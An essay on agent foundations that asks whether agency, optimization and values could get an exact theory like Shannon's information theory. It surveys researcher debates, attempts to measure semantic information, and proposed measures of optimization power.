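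The essay grew out of an argument with a friend about morality. Ngo said that evolution had given people a jumble of intuitions, so they could accept some contradictions in what they valued. The friend compared this to adopting as an axiom the intuition that 51 is prime, when it is 3 times 17. Ngo thought morality was more like taste in food. The friend said that such a contradiction would break Ngo's thinking if his brain were made far larger, and Ngo replied that there might be no single correct way to enlarge it. If he is right, "what this person would want after ideal reflection" may not describe anything definite, and a theory of values could not rely on it.

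Kosoy objected that biologists can define fitness quite precisely once they agree on what counts as a descendant. Ngo answered that one could just as easily define intelligence as expected performance on a broad range of tasks, but that this would only give a way to measure intelligence, whereas he wanted a model of how it works.

Channel capacity can be defined by what codes can achieve or by a formula that engineers use to calculate it from the line's noise. Without the formula, capacity would have been rather like fitness, a real and important quantity that people could estimate only by trial and error.

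### Exact theorems about a messy quantity

In a later review of Ngo's essay, Demski agreed that rationality was closer to fitness than to momentum, but didn't think this counted against studying it. Biologists regard fitness as an important subject without worrying much about how real it is. Demski compared MIRI to someone who notices the similarities among animals and urges biologists to invent the theory of evolution, and the critics to people who tell biologists they can do without it.

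Filan pointed out that evolutionary theory contains exact mathematics, such as the Price equation. In its simplest form, for a trait that offspring inherit unchanged, the equation gives the change in the trait's average from one generation to the next:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄.

Here z is the trait, w is the number of offspring, and a bar marks an average. Suppose half the moths in a wood are dark and leave three offspring each, while the pale half leave one each. Let z be 1 for a dark moth and 0 for a pale one. The average of w is 2 and the average of wz is 1.5, so the covariance is 1.5 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.5. The share of dark moths rises by 0.5/2 = 0.25, from a half to three-quarters.

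The equation holds whatever makes the dark moths fitter. But somebody has to count the offspring, because no equation derives the numbers three and one from the colour of the bark and the eyesight of the local birds. Similarly, the formula for entropy is exact, but nobody knows the probabilities needed to apply it to English. The comparison with fitness is therefore less discouraging than Ngo intended. However, a theory of agency like this would take an agent's goals or abilities as inputs, and those are what people in alignment most want to find out.

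Ngo accepted some of this and restated the claim. He now said that some concepts make sense in ordinary cases but not at the extreme. One animal can be fitter than another, but it's hard to say whether a perfectly fit animal would live for ever, have infinitely many young, or be something else. One system can be more intelligent than another even if "perfect rationality" means nothing, and Ngo thought that MIRI mostly studied perfect rationality. Demski replied that the field had inherited that ideal from Bayesian decision theory and was trying to make it more realistic. Logical induction, for example, describes how a reasoner with limited computing power can improve over time. Ngo doubted that this approach would achieve much if the ideal was incoherent.

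Shannon also worked with an extreme case, endlessly long messages, but he proved that real codes approach the limit. Nobody has proved anything comparable about agents in general.

### How much precision engineers need

Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, argued with Demski about what an imprecise theory is good for. Engineers build complicated things in layers. A programmer who writes "x + y" in Python can rely on getting the sum without thinking about the circuits that compute it. People have built search engines on top of logic gates because each layer almost never fails. Shah thought a theory had to make extremely precise and accurate predictions before anyone could build several layers on it.

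Filan offered counterexamples. Theories of management are loose, yet advice based on them seems to make companies more productive, and the founders of the United States used liberal political theory to help design a government. Shah replied that these theories had supported things one level above them, but that supporting something two levels up would be very hard. A theory from MIRI would first have to change machine learning, which would then have to produce safe AI.

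Filan also observed that some transistors in a computer can fail without stopping it, because the designers allowed for failures. A theory of agency might support further layers in the same way if it came with error bars. Shah expected the error bars to be too wide to be useful, as they usually are in theories of why neural networks work on new data. Demski had in mind a different standard, from computer security, where a good argument depends on a few assumptions that are each very likely to be true, rather than on predicting everything an attacker will do. But Shah pointed out that the assumptions must be about the system that somebody actually builds.

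The bit easily meets Shah's standard, since someone who writes software for video calls doesn't need to know anything about the noise in an undersea cable. A theory of agency will need similar precision to be as useful to engineers as the bit is. Dovetail's more modest hope, that theory will steer engineers towards some projects and away from others, requires much less precision.

Filan expected a theory of reasoning with limited resources to be about as neat as electromagnetism, where engineers still have to look up the properties of their materials. He saw the alternative as a theory about as precise as explanations of why the Industrial Revolution began in England. Demski disagreed with both comparisons and expected something like the mathematics of evolution.

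### The concepts that nobody remembers

Altair, one of the optimists, writes in *Agent foundations* (2025) that he is "pretty sure" there is a "nature-carving concept" (one that matches a real division in the world) of a corrigible agent, and another of powerful optimizers that don't keep making themselves more powerful. His model is the theory of computation, much of which mathematicians worked out before anyone had built a general-purpose computer.

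In the comments on that post, Ngo wrote that his position had changed dramatically over the previous few years. He now accepted something very close to the realism of which he had been the best-known critic, and thought people should treat sociology and ethics much more like physics. But he gave no argument there against the fitness comparison, so his change of mind doesn't affect the strength of the case he made in 2018.

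Another commenter on the post argued that the precedents mislead because people mostly hear about the elegant mathematics that turned out to describe the world, which is a tiny fraction of all elegant mathematics. For every short, beautiful set of rules that fits reality, infinitely many don't, so elegance is poor evidence that a theory is true. On this view, the theory of computation might be a one-off.

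For support, the commenter quoted Connor Leahy, who runs an AI safety company. In the discussion of Wei Dai's post *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy* (2023), Leahy doubted that "metaphilosophy" (the study of how philosophy works), like "consciousness", referred to anything coherent, but allowed that there might be something deep to find, as there had been with computation. He did not mention agency or call computation an exception. The 2025 commenter drew that conclusion, though it is a fair one to consider.

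In the 2018 discussion, a commenter called Villiam imagined two groups of early astronomers. One insists that planets must follow a simple mathematical rule and therefore move in circles, while the other says that nature is too complicated for any such rule. The first group is wrong about the circles, but its intellectual heirs eventually find the answer, because the second group has no reason to keep looking. Ngo replied that planets are unusually easy to describe mathematically. If the two groups were studying what makes people happy, or what makes new companies succeed, the first might spend years on ever more elegant equations while the second learned something from experiments. Each argument works for its own subject, but neither shows whether agency is more like the motion of planets or more like happiness and business success.

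A 2025 reply to the selection argument listed some successes of abstract thinking, including Einstein's thought experiments, Turing machines and information theory. It argued that most experiments are forgotten too, yet nobody gives up experimenting because of it. It also argued that counting successes and failures ignores how much the successes were worth. If one attempt in a hundred produced something as valuable as information theory, the ninety-nine failures might be acceptable.

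That is a good argument for trying to formalize agency, but it doesn't make success more likely. The critic also replied that researchers discard failed ideas because experiments expose them, whereas an untested theory can be wrong for a long time without anyone noticing. Nobody seems to have compiled a list of attempted formalizations, so the success rate could be one in three or one in a thousand.

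Ngo had earlier suggested two entries for the other side of the list, in an exchange included in the log of Shah and Yudkowsky's discussions in late 2021. They were the investor George Soros's theory of reflexivity, which describes how people's beliefs change the markets they are trying to understand, and the theory of self-organization. In Ngo's view, neither idea is defined well enough, outside very special cases, to give reliable predictions.

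### Crabs, successors and proteins

A sceptic on LessWrong gave three reasons why the True Names Wentworth hopes to find might not exist or might not help, but admitted that most of the examples were bad.

One reason to think agency is a different kind of concept from information is that it may have no True Name. A crab or a ghost may not have one either. Several separate lineages of crustaceans have evolved a flat, wide body with the tail tucked underneath, and in everyday use "crab" refers roughly to that shape. Biologists can explain why the shape recurs, but they have no exact property that all crabs and only crabs share. People might use "agent" in the same way, for a rough pattern that many different mechanisms produce.

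A definition can also be precise and still miss what people care about. MIRI's work on "tiling agents" studies when an agent that builds a successor, which may build another, can prove that the successor will serve its goals. The sceptic granted that this might be the True Name of something. But people want to know whether an AI's successors will be trustworthy. A rigorous proof is only one possible reason to trust them, and real systems may never have such a proof.

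Finally, the hard part may be applying the concept of agency to real systems. The Standard Model of particle physics covers every force that matters when a protein folds, but it did little to help biologists predict a protein's shape. For that they had to wait for AlphaFold, a neural network trained on proteins whose shapes were already known.

An optimist replied that the Standard Model also covers the origin of species, and nobody would expect to understand species through particles. On this view, the protein example only shows that particle physics has the wrong concepts for the job. The optimist would also replace the question about crabs with the question of how crab-like things use abstractions to achieve their goals. But asking this means assuming that "goals" and "abstractions" are more exact than "crab", which the sceptic doubts.

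The optimist also argued that nearly every concept looks messy before somebody understands it. Newton's early notes on optics, for example, are mostly a list of things he had noticed. This is true, but concepts that stayed messy must have looked the same at that stage. Randomness is a more persuasive example. A random string of digits has no pattern, but Kolmogorov described this lack of pattern exactly, by saying that no program much shorter than the string can print it. A messy subject can therefore have an exact theory that describes the messiness itself.

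### Agency and life

In the post *We are confused about agency*, Cole Wyeth, who works on the theory of agents at the University of Waterloo, argues with about 65 per cent confidence that this slogan of the field is inaccurate. Statistics, economics, game theory and learning theory already share many powerful ideas about agents. Wyeth compares what we still don't understand about agency to what we don't understand about life.

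Biologists know principles that apply to nearly all organisms, such as evolution by natural selection and the use of DNA, and thermodynamics sets limits that no organism can escape. But living things work by many different mechanisms, and biologists have managed very well without a formula that defines life or measures how alive something is. Wyeth thinks agents are similar, an "empirical cluster" of systems that learn, plan and steer towards narrow targets. When another commenter listed borderline cases, Wyeth counted a nematode worm and the company Amazon as agents, but not natural selection. Wyeth considered a thermostat a very weak agent or none at all, and thought the idea was only sometimes useful for the United Kingdom.

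Wyeth's *What makes a theory of intelligence useful?* also proposes judging how far a theory can be trusted by whether its results depend on its arbitrary choices. Turing's theory of computation does extremely well on this test. Exactly the same functions remain computable if one changes the number of symbols on the machine's tape, or replaces the machine with the lambda calculus, a quite different system.

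Solomonoff induction does nearly as well. Its predictions depend on the choice of programming language, but if a 1,000-bit program can translate one language into another, a code based on predictions in the second language needs at most 1,000 more bits than a code based on the first, however long the data. AIXI is less robust because it has to act as well as predict. A bad enough choice of language might make it assign such a high probability to disaster from an unfamiliar action that it never tries the action, and so never gets evidence to the contrary.

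Wyeth expects the choices to matter a lot for agents that are physically part of their world. The best agent in Conway's Game of Life, a simple universe of cells on a grid, probably looks nothing like the best agent in our universe. Demski similarly told Filan that any theory that accounts for ordinary differences in computing time has to depend on the hardware. In Shannon's theory, by contrast, changing the base of the logarithm only changes the unit.

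Ngo disagreed with Wyeth and took the slogan to mean that expected utility maximization, the present theory of rational choice, has flaws that point to a much better theory, just as flaws in the physics of 1900 pointed to relativity. Wyeth replied that expected utility works well for ideal agents, and saw no reason to think that limited agents have an elegant theory of their own. Another commenter suggested that a theory of limited agents should turn into the theory of ideal agents as the agents become less limited. Wyeth agreed that such a theory would have to meet this condition, but noted that this doesn't show the theory exists.

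There are many partial theories. Herbert Simon proposed in 1955 to replace the perfectly rational "economic man" with a decision-maker with realistic information and computing power. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality*, the term "bounded rationality" now covers a wide range of accounts, from economics and psychology to biology and computer science. The lack of one agreed theory after seventy years of work fits Wyeth's view, but it would also fit a field in which no one has yet done what Shannon did for information.

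Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, formerly a researcher at MIRI, drew the opposite conclusion from the comparison with life. Before Darwin, people could also have said that biology had plenty of knowledge and many diverse mechanisms, but they would have been missing its most important idea. A biologist in 1900 had that idea without knowing how genes regulate one another. Wyeth had given embryos and ecosystems as examples of things whose development has no simple explanation. Benson-Tilsen thought a mind should be easier to characterize than either, because it can aim itself at an outcome and correct its course.

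This is the best reply to Wyeth, and it shows that a great discovery about agency may still lie ahead. But Darwin explained how living things come to be as they are without defining life or providing a way to measure it. A similar discovery about agency could transform the subject without providing a quantity that anyone could calculate the way engineers calculate channel capacity.

### What each side should expect to find

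These disagreements have different consequences for what researchers should find when they try to define agency, optimization and values.

| | If agency is like information | If agency is like fitness or life |
|---|---|---|
| Definitions from different starting points | Agree, apart from the unit | Depend on arbitrary choices |
| What a definition leaves out | Things its users can do without | Some of what people care about |
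| Finding a system's goals | Possible from its behaviour or workings, with few assumptions | Requires assumptions that observation can't supply |
| Applying theorems to real systems | Gives predictions in advance | Mostly explains things afterwards |

Agency may be like information in some respects but not others. Demski's position implies exact theorems, like the Price equation, with inputs that have to be estimated case by case. Or optimization may turn out to have a general mathematical theory, as information does, while values, like life, do not.

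The last row is in dispute. In the 2021 exchange, Ngo asked Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, for impressive predictions made in advance, as a way to tell "crisp abstractions from evocative metaphors". Yudkowsky replied that this was the wrong test for some ideas. Newton's theory of gravity led astronomers to Neptune, but probability theory has made no comparable prediction, and people trust it for other reasons. For such ideas, he thought people should ask how closely a real system matches the abstraction. Ngo placed evolution halfway between the two theories, as partly a new abstraction and partly a new fact about the world.

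Yudkowsky is right that nobody should expect a piece of mathematics to lead to the discovery of a planet. Yet information theory is as mathematical as probability theory, and it came close to passing Ngo's test. It implied that codes as good as turbo codes were possible, and it did so 45 years before anyone built one.

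## Whether Shannon clarified the concept of information or replaced it

Shannon's theory ignored what messages mean, which is partly why it could imply that codes like turbo codes were possible. Shannon wrote in 1948 that the "semantic aspects of communication are irrelevant to the engineering problem". That was true for a telephone company, but people who ask for information usually want to know something, and entropy doesn't measure whether they learn it. Anyone who hopes to repeat Shannon's success with agency also has to decide what to leave out, so it matters what he lost by leaving out meaning and whether anyone has managed to add it back to the theory.

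### What entropy ignores

Shannon's four-letter source is equally likely to emit BAD and DBA, and his code uses six digits for each, although BAD is an English word and DBA is nonsense. By Shannon's measure, nonsense can even contain more information than meaningful text. Typing at random on 26 letter keys produces 4.7 bits per letter, while English has an entropy of about one bit per letter.

Warren Weaver, in *The Mathematics of Communication* (1949), explained that "information" in Shannon's theory concerns what a sender could say rather than what the sender does say. A choice between two equally likely messages carries one bit, even if one message is the King James Bible and the other is "Yes", because the bit measures the choice and not the content of either text. Weaver compared the theory to a telegraph clerk who ignores whether a telegram is sad, joyous or embarrassing.

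Weaver also distinguished three levels at which communication can fail. The symbols may arrive inaccurately, the receiver may misunderstand them, or the receiver may understand them but not do what the sender wanted. If someone asks "Do you understand me?" in Polish and hears "Yes, I do" in Japanese, every sound may have arrived accurately without either person understanding the other. Shannon's theory deals with accuracy. Weaver hoped to extend it to meaning and conduct. He imagined adding a "semantic receiver" to Shannon's diagram to decode each message a second time, but he defined no quantity for it to use.

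By Carnap's criteria, entropy is exact, simple and very fruitful, but only partly similar to the everyday concept of information. It fits the ordinary judgements that you learn nothing from a message whose content you already knew, that you learn more from a surprising one, and that the amounts add up when messages are unrelated. But people also expect information to be about something, and usually to be true. Shannon knew this, and wrote in a little-known 1953 paper that entropy "can hardly be said to represent the actual information" (quoted in *Breaking through the classical Shannon entropy limit*, Lastras, Trager and colleagues, 2025). According to *TMI*, a chapter of the Shannon biography *A Mind at Play*, Robert Fano said that neither he nor Shannon liked the name "information theory", because the theory is about the transmission of information.

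Shannon therefore clarified one part of the old concept, how far a message narrows a set of possibilities, and dropped the rest. Carnap would have had no objection in principle, since he approved of zoologists doing much the same with "fish". Telephone engineers didn't need the parts Shannon dropped, but someone who wants to know whether a report is true does need them.

### Attempts to put meaning back

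Carnap himself wanted a theory of semantic information, which Shannon had left out. In *An Outline of a Theory of Semantic Information*, Carnap and Bar-Hillel (1952) complained that people who officially excluded meaning sometimes drew conclusions about it anyway. Carnap and Bar-Hillel set out to measure the information in a sentence, regardless of who sends it or how often.

"An Outline of a Theory of Semantic Information" uses the example of a census of three inhabitants, a, b and c, which records only whether each is male or female and whether each is young or old. Each inhabitant can be one of four kinds, so the community has 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 possible states. A sentence is informative because it rules out some of these states. "Inhabitant a is a young male and b is a young female" rules out 60 and leaves four, one for each kind that c could be.

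Let m be the probability of a sentence in the absence of any evidence, which is the total weight of the states in which it is true. Carnap and Bar-Hillel defined two measures of its information:

cont = 1 − m

inf = log2(1/m).

If all 64 states have equal weight, m for the sentence about a and b is 4/64, so cont is 15/16 and inf is 4 bits. The formula for inf looks like Shannon's, but m is the probability that a sentence is true, whereas Shannon's probabilities are how often a source sends each message.

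Carnap and Bar-Hillel needed two measures, inf and cont, because their intuitions about information conflicted. One intuition is that each new independent fact should add the same amount of information. Inf satisfies this by adding one bit each time, but with cont the first fact adds 1/2, the next 1/4 and the next 1/8. Another intuition is that the amounts for two sentences should add up only if the sentences have no content in common. "a is male" and "b is young" are independent but share content, because each implies "a is male or b is young". Cont fits this intuition, but inf adds their amounts anyway. Carnap and Bar-Hillel concluded that no measure could satisfy every requirement, and that "amount of information" must cover at least two concepts. "Agency" may also cover more than one.

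Their best-known result is that a contradiction carries the most information possible. The sentence "a is male and a is not male" rules out all 64 states, so m is zero, cont has its maximum value, 1, and inf is infinite. Carnap and Bar-Hillel accepted this, writing that a contradiction "asserts too much; it is too informative to be true". A mathematical truth, such as 17 × 19 = 323, rules out nothing and so carries no information, although a child might well learn something from it. They explained that their theory suits an ideal receiver who already knows all of logic and mathematics, and compared it to the physics of ideal gases, which is useful even though no real gas is ideal.

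The philosopher Luciano Floridi's theory avoids the result about contradictions by requiring information to be true. In *Information and veridicality*, Fresco and Michael reject that requirement for any concept of information meant to help explain how people think. They argue that the result seems paradoxical only under certain assumptions, including that information and informativeness are the same thing.

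The choice of m, which assigns a weight to each possible state of the world, makes the theory less like Shannon's. With equal weights, learning that a and b are young doesn't make it any more likely that c is young, so nobody could learn from experience. Carnap and Bar-Hillel therefore thought that science needs unequal weights, and many sets of weights meet their conditions. Nobody can estimate the weights by counting how often the world turns out to be in each state, the way an engineer can estimate Shannon's probabilities by counting letters.

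Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018), in *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, define semantic information as the information about its surroundings that a system needs to go on existing. They identify it by comparing what happens to the system with what would happen if someone scrambled the correlations between the system and its surroundings. For example, birds that hide food remember where they put it. If someone moved each bird to a random forest, its memories would no longer match the hiding places, and more of the birds would die within a year. Swapping rocks between fields would not change how long the rocks last.

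To measure semantic information, Kolchinsky and Wolpert choose a viability function, which measures how well the system has maintained itself after a given time. They use the negative entropy of the system's state, because only a tiny fraction of the ways to arrange a bacterium's atoms make a living bacterium. They then look for the scrambling that removes the most mutual information without changing the viability. The mutual information that remains is the semantic information.

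In their simplest model, food is equally likely to be in any of five places in a row, and an agent starts in the middle knowing which one. The agent has log₂ 5, or 2.32, bits of information about the food. But it can eat anything within one step, so it doesn't matter to the agent which of the three middle places has the food. Scrambling that distinction leaves three cases, with probabilities 1/5, 3/5 and 1/5 and an entropy of 1.37 bits. So 1.37 of the 2.32 bits are meaningful.

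These numbers depend on the scientist's choice of system boundary, timescale, starting conditions and viability function. Kolchinsky and Wolpert acknowledge this. They also acknowledge that low entropy does not guarantee that a system keeps its identity, since a rhinoceros and a human both have low entropy. They prove that semantic information never exceeds mutual information, but they have no counterpart to the coding theorems. *Semantic Information in a model of Resource Gathering Agents* (2023) tests the measure on a simulated forager. *The Physics of Life* (2025) describes the main finding as a plateau, where the forager can lose some of its correlations with its surroundings without becoming less likely to survive.

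Kolchinsky and Wolpert also suggest that a system is an autonomous agent to the extent that it has a large amount of semantic information. This definition derives agency from Shannon's quantities, but survival is the only goal it covers. A Bach lover's knowledge of when a concert starts is meaningless by this measure unless it helps keep the person alive. Kolchinsky and Wolpert reply that almost any agent has to survive to achieve its other goals. That is plausible, but two agents that both need to survive may have opposite goals.

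### A theorem for receivers who can reason

Lastras, Lenchner and colleagues (2026), a group led by IBM researchers, kept closer to Shannon's method in *New fundamental limits incorporating logical reasoning into Shannon's information theory*. They changed the task and then looked for matching bounds. In their version, the sender, Alice, wants the receiver, Bob, to be able to prove a particular statement. Because Bob can reason, Alice need not send the statement itself. She can send anything that follows from what she knows, as long as Bob can deduce the statement from it.

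As in the census, each statement corresponds to the set of possible worlds in which it is true. Let S be the share of worlds in which everything Alice knows is true, Q the share in which the target statement is true, and R the share in which everything Bob already knows is true. What Alice knows implies the target, and the target implies what Bob knows. The smallest average number of bits that Alice must send, divided by the number of possible worlds, is then

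Λ(S, R − Q), where Λ(a, b) = a log2((a + b)/a) + b log2((a + b)/b).

Suppose that what Alice knows is true in a quarter of the worlds, the target is true in three-quarters, and Bob knows nothing, so R is 1. Bob needs a set of worlds that includes Alice's quarter and excludes the quarter in which the target is false. It doesn't matter which of the remaining worlds his set includes. Alice therefore has to settle a yes-or-no question for only half the worlds, and Λ(1/4, 1/4) is half a bit per world. Telling Bob everything she knows would take 0.81 bits per world, and so would sending the target statement itself.

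Lastras and colleagues proved that a method can come arbitrarily close to this limit when the number of possible worlds is large. They also proved that no method can beat the limit, but only by assuming, roughly, that the statements true in each world are chosen at random, independently of the other worlds. Ordinary statements don't fit this assumption. For example, "Inhabitant a is male" is true in exactly half the worlds of the census, but those worlds form an obvious pattern, so Alice can describe them in a few bits. The lower bound therefore has little bearing on such statements.

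Oddly, the theorem implies that Bob usually ends up able to prove more than the target, because the sets of worlds that take the fewest bits to describe leave out some worlds that didn't matter. It also implies that Alice needs no more bits when she doesn't know what Bob knows than when she does, provided she wants him to be able to prove everything she can. In a separate model, which Lastras and colleagues call an "unrealistic cartoon", Bob has false beliefs. IBM Research's *What happens when information theory accounts for reasoning?* reports that correcting them can take infinitely more bits, in relative terms, than filling a gap in his knowledge. When S is 0.1, correcting Bob always takes less than half a bit per world, and the ratio becomes infinite only because the number of bits needed to fill the gap falls to zero.

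Still, this theory has a task with a checkable result and a pair of matching bounds, so Shannon's methods can evidently handle one aspect of meaning, logical consequence. If Alice and Bob replaced "cow" with "teapot" in every sentence, no quantity in this theory or in Carnap and Bar-Hillel's would change. Both theories describe how sentences are logically related, but not what makes a word refer to cows. The 2025 version of the IBM paper acknowledges that semantic information theory has not yet had anything like the impact of Shannon's.

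### The bandwagon

Many people outside engineering took up Shannon's theory before there was a theory of meaning. In December 1953 *Fortune* magazine introduced "The Information Theory" to the general public and suggested that peace and security might depend more on it than on demonstrations of Einstein's famous equation. Shannon had read a draft and told its writer that the theory was not in the same league as relativity. Scientists soon applied information theory to birdsong. In 1955 the chairman of the engineers' professional group on information theory asked its members whether they should extend their interests to management, biology and psychology.

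Shannon replied in *The Bandwagon* (1956), a one-page editorial. He wrote that information theory had "perhaps been ballooned to an importance beyond its actual accomplishments", and that its basic results had a very specific aim that was not necessarily relevant to psychology, economics or other social sciences. He expected many of its concepts to prove useful in those fields, but warned that applying them was "not a trivial matter of translating words to a new domain". Whether people sometimes behave like ideal decoders, for instance, is an experimental question, not a mathematical one, and must be tested under many different conditions.

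Psychology is the best-documented case. George Miller described psychologists who used words like "redundancy" and "channel capacity" in "surprising contexts", which puzzled their colleagues. But the theory also had real successes. In 1952 W. E. Hick showed that the time people take to react to one of several signals rises roughly with the logarithm of the number of signals, as expected if people process information at a steady rate. Other psychologists applied the theory to the perception of patterns.

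Within a couple of decades such work had declined. R. Duncan Luce, a mathematical psychologist, asked why in *Whatever happened to information theory in psychology?* (2003). According to the summary in *From Efficient Coding to Information Gain*, he answered that psychologists had trouble measuring how uncertain people feel and connecting uncertainty with how good or bad the possible outcomes are. A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit whether a penny or a person's life is at stake, but nobody would expect people to approach the two tosses in the same way.

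John Pierce admired Shannon's theory, but in 1961 he complained that much of the psychological work based on it merely attached new terms to "old and vague ideas", as if the terms would clarify them by "sympathetic magic" (quoted in Mind Hacks' *information theory and psychology*, 2016). The theory remained sound, but psychologists needed some of what Shannon had left out. Researchers could misuse a theory of agency in the same way if they borrowed its vocabulary for questions that its definitions did not cover.

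### Bits about human values

Two participants in a forum discussion of AI alignment disagreed about what a bit is. One held that a bit is whatever lets someone halve the space they are searching, so people have no information about a thing if they can't use what they have to get closer to it. The other objected that channel capacity is only an upper limit on what people can do with a channel. Someone with an excellent line to a person who speaks another language needs a translator rather than more bits. The objector also doubted that alignment was a search problem, because even if someone found human values in the space of possible values, nobody would know how to give an AI those values or any others.

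The defender of bits answered that Shannon's formula measures the amount of information without defining what information is, which people occasionally find "philosophically funny". Asking what information is soon leads to asking what it is about. An AI's objective raises the same problem, because it is a mathematical function and something has to connect it to the things in the world it is supposed to be about. On this view, the main difficulty in alignment is getting bits that are about human values, rather than collecting enough bits.

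The objector then asked why human values had to be involved if people could describe the effect they wanted using natural abstractions, the concepts that Wentworth expects different minds to share. The defender agreed that values would then be unnecessary, and saw this as one of the idea's attractions. But this only moves the problem, because somebody still has to decide which effect to ask for.

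### What a theory of agency could leave out

A theory of agency need not depend on whether an agent is made of neurons or transistors, just as a bit is the same on a copper wire as in a radio signal. It could probably also leave out consciousness, at least if its purpose is to predict what agents will do. But Shannon left out what messages mean, and the counterpart for agency is what an agent's goals are about, which is much harder to leave out.

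An AI that makes as many diamonds as it can and one that destroys as many as it can may be equally good at learning and planning. A theory that ignored the content of goals would not distinguish them, just as entropy does not distinguish BAD from DBA. Shannon could ignore content because the people at both ends of a telephone line already understood each other. The developers of a powerful AI can't assume that it understands what they want or that it wants the same thing. Whether it does is the question that matters most to them, and a theory that ignored content would leave it out.

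A theory of agency could instead take the goal as an input, as Shannon's treatment of speech takes a measure of error. Hearing tests could supply that measure for speech, but nobody has an equivalent test for human values. Kolchinsky and Wolpert use survival as the goal, which is easier to define than what people value but is not the same thing.

In 1949, Weaver gave a version of a good defense of theories that leave out content. He argued that limits on accuracy also apply to meaning and effect. If only ten bits get through, the receiver can distinguish at most 1,024 instructions, whatever they are. Limits like this can make people safer. In Wentworth's story about the radio leak, engineers who reduce the mutual information to zero protect every secret equally well, without having to know what the secrets are about. Similarly, a theorem that held for agents with any goal would help people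 who did not know their AI's goal, and people probably won't know it.

Such limits are more useful for preventing things than for achieving them. A computer with no connection to the outside world can't send out anything harmful or useful. To get answers from an AI, people have to let some bits through, and the number of bits does not limit the harm. Lastras and colleagues give the example of a sensor that tells a car when to stop. One bit from the sensor may save a life if the sensor is reliable, but is worthless if it is faulty. A theory of agency that left out content might let people calculate how many different outcomes an AI could choose between by using a particular channel, but they would have to know what those outcomes were to find out whether any would be a disaster.

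## Whether a theorem singles out a measure of optimization

Even if a theory of agency can't leave out what goals are about, it might include a measure of how far something has pushed the world towards a goal, whatever the goal is. Optimization is the concept in agent foundations that most resembles information. An optimizer narrows down what happens, much as a message narrows down what its receiver thinks possible. In *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel (2023) ask whether optimization, like information, could be measured on one scale in every setting.

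### Bits of optimization

The best-known proposal comes from Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*. It needs an ordering, which ranks the possible outcomes, and a baseline, which gives each outcome's probability if nobody is optimizing. Let P be the baseline probability of an outcome at least as good as the one that happened. The optimization power is then

log2(1/P) bits.

An outcome among the best 1 in 1,024 counts as 10 bits, because 1,024 is 2^10. Someone drawing outcomes at random from the baseline would need 1,024 attempts on average to do as well. Many real achievements score far higher. Yudkowsky remarks that someone shuffling the letters of a book would need far more than a trillion attempts to produce a play as good as Shakespeare's.

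Yudkowsky also meant the measure to help people detect optimizers, since a high score means the outcome would be very surprising without one. A commenter pointed out that this doesn't quite follow, because if any optimizer in the area would achieve at least 100 bits, an outcome of 10 bits is evidence that there isn't one.

Suppose a friend drives you to the airport through a city you don't know. There are ten junctions, the car can turn left or right at each, and only one of the 1,024 possible routes ends at the airport. The score for this one drive depends on the baseline and on what the passenger wants:

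| Baseline driver | What the passenger wants | P | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turns at random | The airport | 1/1,024 | 10 |
| Makes each correct turn with probability 0.9 | The airport | 0.35 | 1.5 |
| Turns at random | The airport or any of 31 places near it | 32/1,024 | 5 |
| Turns at random | Anywhere except the airport | 1 | 0 |

The answer can reasonably depend on the ordering, because people always optimize for something. The baseline is more of a problem. Unlike the probabilities of Shannon's sources, it can't be estimated by counting, because nobody observes what would have happened without the optimizer. It can't be taken from the passenger's beliefs either, since the passenger expects to reach the airport whichever way the friend turns. To get 10 bits, the passenger has to ignore the fact that the friend is aiming at anything but keep everything else they know about the city and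 the car, which requires already knowing which part of the world is the optimizer.

Readers of *Towards Measures of Optimisation* made similar complaints. One objected that somebody who could predict everything would never find an optimizer. Altair answered that the measure quantifies how much optimization is happening and doesn't define optimization, just as length is a property of objects but doesn't define what an object is. Another reader replied that length, unlike surprise, doesn't depend on the observer. Getting a taco is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert, so a sensible baseline has to reflect how difficult things are, and this reader called working that out "the entire problem".

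Bits of optimization don't measure how much an outcome is worth. A commenter on *How to measure optimisation power* imagined a problem whose solutions are worth between 0 and 1, with half of them worth at least 0.99. One bit of optimization is enough to get one of these, and another hundred bits can add at most 0.01. *Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* (2024) points out that an ordering of states also gives no natural way to score a period of time. One can score the period by its worst or median state, but adding up the ranks treats every step in the ordering as equally important.

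### Flint's basin of attraction

Alex Flint's *The ground of optimization* (2020) defines an optimizing system without mentioning a baseline. On this definition, a physical process optimizes if it reliably brings some part of the world into a narrow range of configurations, the target, wherever in a much wider range, the "basin", that part started. It must still get there if something knocks it off course. A marble in a bowl is one example. Flint doesn't separate the optimizer from the thing it optimizes, so there is no need to find the agent first.

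A simple method for calculating the square root of 2 starts with any positive number, averages it with 2 divided by that number, and repeats the step with the result. Starting from 100, the first three results are 50.01, 25.03 and 12.55, and the ninth is 1.4142, which is correct to four decimal places. If a fault changes the number to 7 halfway through, the calculation still converges to the square root of 2.

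*Motivations for the Definition of an Optimisation Space* uses this kind of calculation to show that it isn't obvious how small the target has to be when there are infinitely many configurations. By Cantor's way of comparing infinite sets, a short interval around the square root of 2 contains as many numbers as the whole basin, so the target is no smaller than the basin. With finitely many states, one can count them. If 1,024 starting states all lead to one final state, the natural score is log2 1,024, or 10 bits, which is Yudkowsky's measure with a baseline that makes every state equally likely. Flint's definition helps decide whether a system optimizes, but measuring how much it optimizes requires bringing back something like a baseline.

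### Utility as description length

An ordering of outcomes also can't settle choices between gambles. In Altair's example, five outcomes rank from A, the worst, to E, the best. Is a 30 per cent chance of B and a 70 per cent chance of D better than a 40 per cent chance of A and a 60 per cent chance of E? The answer depends on how much better E is than D, which a utility function specifies. Altair thinks that an ordering is enough for optimization and that only agents need utilities, but MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel wanted a measure that used utilities.

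Wentworth had found a connection between utility and bits in 2021. It starts with a utility u(x) for each of a finite number of outcomes and turns these utilities into probabilities:

M(x) = 2^u(x) / Z, where Z = Σ 2^u(x).

The ideal code for a source with these probabilities gives outcome x a codeword of log2(1/M(x)) digits, which is log2 Z − u(x). Averaging over the outcomes that an action might produce gives

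average length = log2 Z − expected utility.

Because Z doesn't depend on the action, the action with the highest expected utility is the one whose outcomes take the fewest digits to describe in this code.

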